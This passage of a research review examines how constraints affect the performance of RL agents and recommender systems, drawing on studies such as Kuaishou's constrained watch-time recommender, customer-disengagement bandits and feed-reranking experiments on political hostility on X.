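Measuring only compliance can miss many failed tasks. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, agents broke no rules in 91.2% of trials with rules, but both complied and completed the task in only 66.8%. In about a quarter of those trials, they followed every rule but failed the task. The benchmark does not include the same tasks without rules, so these figures don't show how many of the failures the rules caused.

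### Few shared tests

In their review of ethical reinforcement learning, Vishwanath and colleagues found that research teams had very few test settings in common. The only widely used type of example was sharing resources fairly among several agents, in settings ranging from simple foraging games to water distribution. The public civility game appeared in four papers, all from the same team.

Researchers therefore mostly compared their methods with agents that had no ethics. Such a comparison can show that a method reduces violations and how much reward the agent loses, but not whether another method would have achieved the same with a smaller loss. The agent with the artificial conscience showed that ethical behaviour in these games doesn't normally require the 47% loss seen in Mujtaba and colleagues' steered agents. If they had compared the steered agents only with the agent that maximises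 points, that loss might have looked normal.

Scores aren't comparable even between closely related benchmarks. Tomilin and colleagues based several tasks on Safety-Gymnasium but made them harder, and they warn against comparing the scores with published results for the originals. A percentage loss on one benchmark is therefore a poor predictor of the loss on another, even when the robot and the type of constraint are the same.

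## What constraints cost in recommender systems

A formula determines a simulated robot's reward, but a recommender's reward comes from people, who may respond to a constraint by clicking less or leaving. Researchers study these responses with logged data, simulations and live experiments. Logs record how people reacted, but only to what the old recommender showed them. A simulation can test any recommendation over any period, but the simulated people behave as the researchers programmed them to. A live experiment shows how people react to the constrained recommender, though it may end too soon to show whether they keep coming back.

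### When exploration drives people away

A constraint can sometimes help an agent earn more reward. In *Learning Personalized Product Recommendations with Customer Disengagement*, Bastani, Harsha and colleagues study a case where the gain comes from exploring less. In their model, a new customer has unknown tastes and tolerates any product whose expected value to them is above some threshold. After each recommendation below that threshold, the customer leaves for good with probability p.

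No algorithm can keep everyone under these conditions. If some newcomers tolerate only product A and others only product B, any first recommendation will be wrong for some of them.

Ordinary bandits can do much worse. Suppose each product reveals nothing about the others, so the agent can learn whether a customer likes a product only by recommending it. A bandit built for low regret never stops rechecking products that look inferior, so it keeps recommending products the customer can't tolerate, and the customer may leave after each one. If the chance of leaving, p, is 10%, 48% of customers remain after seven such recommendations and 1% after 44. Bastani and colleagues prove that, for some catalogues, every customer eventually leaves. This also happens with an agent that always recommends what currently looks best, because random variation in the feedback makes it switch between products.

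The theorem describes what happens in the long run with an unfavourable catalogue, not how many customers a typical service would lose in the first hundred recommendations.

Bastani and colleagues propose narrowing the catalogue before the bandit starts. The algorithm uses data on existing customers to estimate the chance that a newcomer will tolerate each product. It then picks the set with the highest total of these estimates in which no two products are more than a distance γ apart, and runs an ordinary bandit on that set. A larger γ makes the set more likely to contain the customer's favourite, but also more likely to contain something intolerable. Customers with unusual tastes are served worse because their favourites are often left out. Bastani and colleagues accept this to keep most customers from leaving.

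A simulation based on MovieLens ratings tested the idea with 200 films and 1,000 simulated users, who each received up to 100 recommendations. Thompson sampling on the narrowed set kept users about as long as the ordinary methods when p, the chance that a bad recommendation made the user leave, was 1%. It kept them 1.8 times as long when p was 10%, 2.14 times at 50% and 2.32 times at 100%.

The simulated users left exactly as the model assumes, so the simulation can't show that real people do. To estimate how much people tolerate, the researchers treated the 15% of users with the fewest ratings as having left disappointed. This group's average rating was 3.56 stars, slightly below the others' 3.67, but people also stop rating films for other reasons.

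The evidence from real customers is also weak. An airline sent the same seven promotional emails to 130,510 members of its loyalty programme. Members were more likely to click on the seventh if the sixth had matched their tastes, even after allowing for how well the seventh matched them. Bastani and colleagues call this result suggestive, and argue that differences between customers can't explain it because everyone received the same emails. But they measured the match using each person's earlier clicks, so people who click on most things would score highly and click again whether or not the sixth email had influenced them.

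A parent's rule is unlikely to bring the same benefit. Narrowing the catalogue helps by removing films the viewer would have disliked, but a ban on horror may remove the films a child likes best.

### Finding out which constraints help

Designers often have only a rough idea of what a good policy looks like. They may believe that variety keeps viewers interested, for example, without knowing whether that means two genres in the last five films or three in the last ten. *Constraint Sampling Reinforcement Learning*, by Mu, Theocharous and colleagues, lets the designer supply several versions of a constraint and has the algorithm learn which are useful.

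Each version gets its own learner, which may take only the actions that its constraint permits. One learner can also run without a constraint. Before each episode, the algorithm chooses the learner with the highest average reward so far plus a bonus, which is larger for learners that it has rarely used. The other learners can also learn from the episode. Afterwards, the algorithm eliminates the learner it has just used if

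- that learner's estimates have barely changed over its last 20 episodes,
- another learner has a higher average reward, and
- a less restricted learner, which may do everything this one may, is still active.

The last condition limits the damage from mistakenly eliminating a constraint that allows the best policy, because the less restricted learner can still find that policy.

Mu and colleagues tested the algorithm in four simulators, three of them based on real data. The table shows how many episodes the alternatives needed to reach 97% of the highest observed reward, as a multiple of the number the algorithm needed.

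| Simulator | Actions | Learner without constraints | Same kind of selection, no elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film recommendations | 5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Algebra exercises for students | 51 | over 20 | 4.5 |
| HIV treatment | 4 | 15.3 | over 20 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 4 | 1.6 | 3.4 |

The benefit was greatest in the algebra task, where an unconstrained learner had 51 exercises to try. The film task was much simpler because the agent chose among only five genres. In the HIV task, none of the constraints allowed the best policy, but the algorithm still learned much faster than an unconstrained learner. These constraints were good treatment plans for other groups of patients, so following them probably produced useful data early.

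A single badly chosen constraint can hurt performance. In the algebra task, the learner with the tightest constraint improved quickly but settled at a much lower reward than the others.

This algorithm shouldn't decide whether to follow a parent's rule. If a ban on horror were one of several candidate constraints, the algorithm would eliminate it if it lowered the child's ratings. Mu and colleagues distinguish their constraints from safety constraints, which the agent must always obey. A designer could combine the two by applying the ban to every learner and letting the algorithm choose among the other constraints.

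### Watch time and other goals at Kuaishou

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of constrained reinforcement learning that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, ran on its own users. The main goal is watch time. Shares, downloads and comments are auxiliary goals, each with a minimum in the formal problem. The researchers explain that watch time comes first because companies compete for people's limited attention, whereas the other responses "could be sacrificed mildly".

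Viewing time is available for every video, but most viewers watch dozens of videos without sharing or commenting. If the agent learns from a sum of all these signals, the frequent one drowns out the rare ones. Cai and colleagues therefore train the agent in two stages. It first learns a policy that maximises interactions. It then learns a second policy that maximises watch time while staying close to the first. With a single auxiliary policy, the ideal probability of recommending video a is proportional to

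q(a) × e^(A(a)/λ).

Here q(a) is the probability that the interaction policy recommends the video, A(a) is the extra watch time expected from it, and λ is the strength of the constraint. Suppose the interaction policy recommends video X 60% of the time and Y 40% of the time, and Y's expected watch time is one unit higher. At λ = 10, the agent recommends Y 42% of the time, close to the interaction policy's 40%. At λ = 1, it recommends Y 64% of the time, and at λ = 0.1, almost always.

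This is a soft constraint. It keeps the agent near a policy that is good for interactions, but it doesn't enforce the minimums in the formal problem.

A later version of the work, *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Xue and colleagues, 2023), includes a test on logged data from a video app. The test gives more weight to records that the new policy is more likely to produce than the old recommender was. If the old recommender showed a video with probability 0.1 and the new one would show it with probability 0.3, the viewer's response counts three times. Capping the weights stops a few records from dominating the result, but makes the estimate less accurate for policies that differ greatly from the old one.

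The table shows estimated changes relative to an agent that imitates the logged recommendations. "Hate" is the dataset's name for a viewer's negative reaction.

| Agent | Watch time | Likes | Comments | "Hate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, one value estimate | +1.7% | +12.6% | +12.5% | +28.1% |
| Weighted sum, separate value estimates | +1.1% | +11.0% | +5.8% | −8.5% |
| Multi-objective, no main goal | −7.4% | −4.9% | +5.2% | −57.0% |
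| Two-stage | +2.2% | +18.8% | +15.6% | −18.8% |

The two-stage agent increased watch time and reduced negative reactions, so up to a point these goals did not conflict. The agent with the fewest negative reactions had the lowest watch time, but it wasn't designed specifically to avoid those reactions, so its 7.4% loss doesn't measure how much watch time is lost by avoiding them. When Cai and colleagues strengthened the two-stage agent's constraint, watch time fell. Beyond a certain point, interactions fell too, which they attribute to the constraint interfering with learning.

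For the live test, the researchers randomly divided Kuaishou's users into groups. In the 2022 version, 80% kept the platform's usual ranking system and each of four agents served 5%. The agents trained for a couple of days before a one-day comparison. The table shows changes relative to the usual system.

| Agent | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of rewards | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
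| Interactions only | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
| Two-stage, as reported in 2022 | +0.336% | +3.324% | +1.785% | −0.618% |
| Two-stage, as reported in 2023 | +0.379% | +3.376% | +1.733% | −0.619% |

The first two rows are identical in both papers, so the 2023 version probably reports the same experiment with a revised last row, though it doesn't explain the revision.

A 0.379% gain in watch time is about 14 seconds a day for someone who watches for an hour a day. Cai and colleagues consider a change of 0.1% in watch time or 1% in interactions statistically significant on this platform. By that standard, the two-stage agent clearly beat the weighted sum on shares, but its advantage in watch time, at most 0.07 percentage points, is not significant.

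No agent maximised watch time alone, so the test also doesn't show how much the auxiliary goals reduced it. Comments fell slightly under every agent even though they were one of the auxiliary goals. The agent's reward recorded only whether the viewer interacted with a video in some way, so more shares could make up for fewer comments. A separate minimum for each type of interaction would have ruled this out.

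A platform ran this test on its own users, which is valuable, but the limits protect things the platform wants more of. The test is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if viewers or regulators imposed limits the platform had no interest in.

### Limits on exposure

Other constraints govern who sees recommendations or whose work appears in them. *Hierarchical Adaptive Contextual Bandits for Resource Constraint based Recommendation* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) deals with a limit on the total number of recommendations. Its algorithm sorts users into classes, estimates the reward from each, and prioritizes the classes with the highest estimates.

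Suppose three equally common classes click on 9%, 6% and 3% of recommendations, and the budget covers half of all visits. The system gets the most clicks by always serving the first class, serving the second class on half of its visits and never serving the third. It then gets 4 clicks per 100 visits, compared with 6 without a budget. Halving recommendations therefore reduces clicks by only a third, but one class gets no recommendations.

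A fairness constraint can prevent that. If every class must receive recommendations on at least a quarter of its visits, the total falls from 4 clicks to 3.75, a loss of about 6%. If all classes must receive them equally often, it falls to 3, a loss of 25%. The loss depends heavily on how strict the constraint is, though both versions could be called fair.

Fairness can also concern the people whose videos or products the system recommends. Cai and colleagues mention earlier work that used reinforcement learning to promote equal exposure for items. How much such a rule reduces clicks depends on how much viewers' tastes differ. If one creator's videos get clicks from 10% of viewers and another's from 8%, giving the second creator a random 30% of recommendations lowers the average click rate from 10% to 9.4%. But if some viewers prefer the second creator, the recommender can show that creator's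 videos to them, and the average falls less or not at all.

The same reasoning applies to the balanced news feed of Kapoor and colleagues, where users set limits on the mix of liberal and conservative articles. A limit on each reader's feed constrains the recommender more than a limit on all feeds combined. Under a combined limit, the system could satisfy the rule by showing liberal articles to liberals and conservative articles to conservatives, without giving anyone a balanced feed.

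### Moving hostile political posts down the feed

Outside researchers can't normally change a platform's algorithm, but a browser extension can reorder a feed before the user sees it. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used this method on X with 1,256 people during the 2024 US presidential campaign (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025). Their preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), describes the experiment in detail.

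A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. The system treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. About 11% of the posts that participants saw before the intervention met this threshold.

The experiment lasted ten days, and feeds were unchanged for the first three. One part, with 727 participants, moved hostile posts far down the feed. The other, with 529, added hostile posts collected from other participants' feeds. Each part had a control group whose feed order was unchanged. Moving hostile posts down reduced exposure to them by 91%, and adding them increased exposure by 23%.

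Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Moving hostile posts down made these feelings 2.1 points warmer than in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 4.1. Adding hostile posts made them 2.5 points cooler. The researchers compare each change with roughly three years of the long-term trend in the United States. In short surveys within the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported 5.1 points less anger and 3.7 points less sadness, out of 100. The effect on emotions was no longer significant in the survey after the experiment.

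The reordering was a soft constraint because users could still reach the hostile posts by scrolling far enough. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team was concerned about censorship, so it did not remove any posts.

The table shows some of the preprint's engagement figures. Reposts and likes are percentages of posts viewed.

| | Control | Fewer hostile posts | Control | More hostile posts |
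|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions per day | 1.53 | 1.49 | 1.65 | 1.53 |
| Reposts | 0.74% | 0.46% | 0.52% | 1.07% |
| Likes | 4.96% | 4.15% | 4.48% | 5.46% |

When people on X saw fewer hostile posts, likes were 16% lower and reposts 38% lower, and both were higher when the researchers added hostile posts. None of these differences was statistically significant, nor was the difference in time spent on X. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that any effect on engagement would be small, which is a firmer conclusion than the data support. The Decoder's news report on the study, *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, describes a slight loss, with less time on the platform and fewer likes for people who saw fewer hostile posts.

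A platform would care about much smaller changes than this experiment could detect. Statistical precision grows with the square root of the number of participants, so if 727 people are just enough to detect a 20% change, detecting the 0.1% change that matters at Kuaishou would take 40,000 times as many. That is about 29 million people, and only a platform can run a test of that size.

The loss of engagement also depends on what replaces the hostile posts. The preprint found that political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. Replacing a hostile post with a moderate political one might therefore not lower engagement, but replacing it with a post about cooking might.

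*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) describes a larger experiment on Facebook, X and Reddit, which aimed to reduce polarization without lowering engagement. Its browser extension could reorder a feed and add posts to it. Between July and September 2024, 17,095 people installed it. The researchers randomly assigned two sevenths to a control group and one seventh to each of five treatments. In every group, the extension held back all results for half a second so that differences in loading time couldn't distort the comparison.

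Only 9,386 people kept the extension for at least a week, and 5,294 still had it on 10 January. If an unpopular ranking led more people to remove the extension, the remaining users would make that ranking look better than it was. Researchers can check for this by comparing how many people left each group.

### Engagement now and later

Cai and colleagues say their goal is long-term watch time, but their agent plans only until the user closes the app. In the live test, it discounted future watch time by a factor of 0.95 per video, so a minute watched 20 videos later counted for about a third as much as a minute watched now. The reward did not depend directly on whether the user came back the next day.

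Short tests can therefore make a constraint look more harmful to a service than it is. Suppose a rule lowers each user's viewing by 2% but reduces the share of users who leave each month from 5% to 4%. A one-day test would record a 2% loss, but total monthly viewing would overtake that of the unconstrained service after about two months and be 11% higher after a year. Short tests can also understate the harm if people put up with a dull feed for a week and then leave.

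Piccardi and colleagues' experiment couldn't settle this either, because they asked participants to use X every day. That makes it hard to tell whether the new ranking would have changed how often people came back.

Even a reliable measure of long-term engagement wouldn't show whether users are worse off. People who saw fewer hostile posts felt less angry and sad while reading, and if they also liked fewer posts, that isn't clearly a loss to them. After the study, 74% of all participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience. Because this figure includes the control groups, it doesn't show that the reordering was harmless, but it gives no sign of widespread frustration.

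One alternative is to ask people directly, and another is to let them choose the ranking and see which settings they keep. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) mentions a study in which users could reorder their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. If people keep such a setting after trying it, that is better evidence that it serves them than a change in their viewing time.

The right measure also depends on who set the limit. When a parent forbids horror films, the child is meant to spend less time watching them, and the relevant loss is how much less the child enjoys the films that replace them. If an adult has asked for help spending less time on their phone, a fall in watch time is a success.
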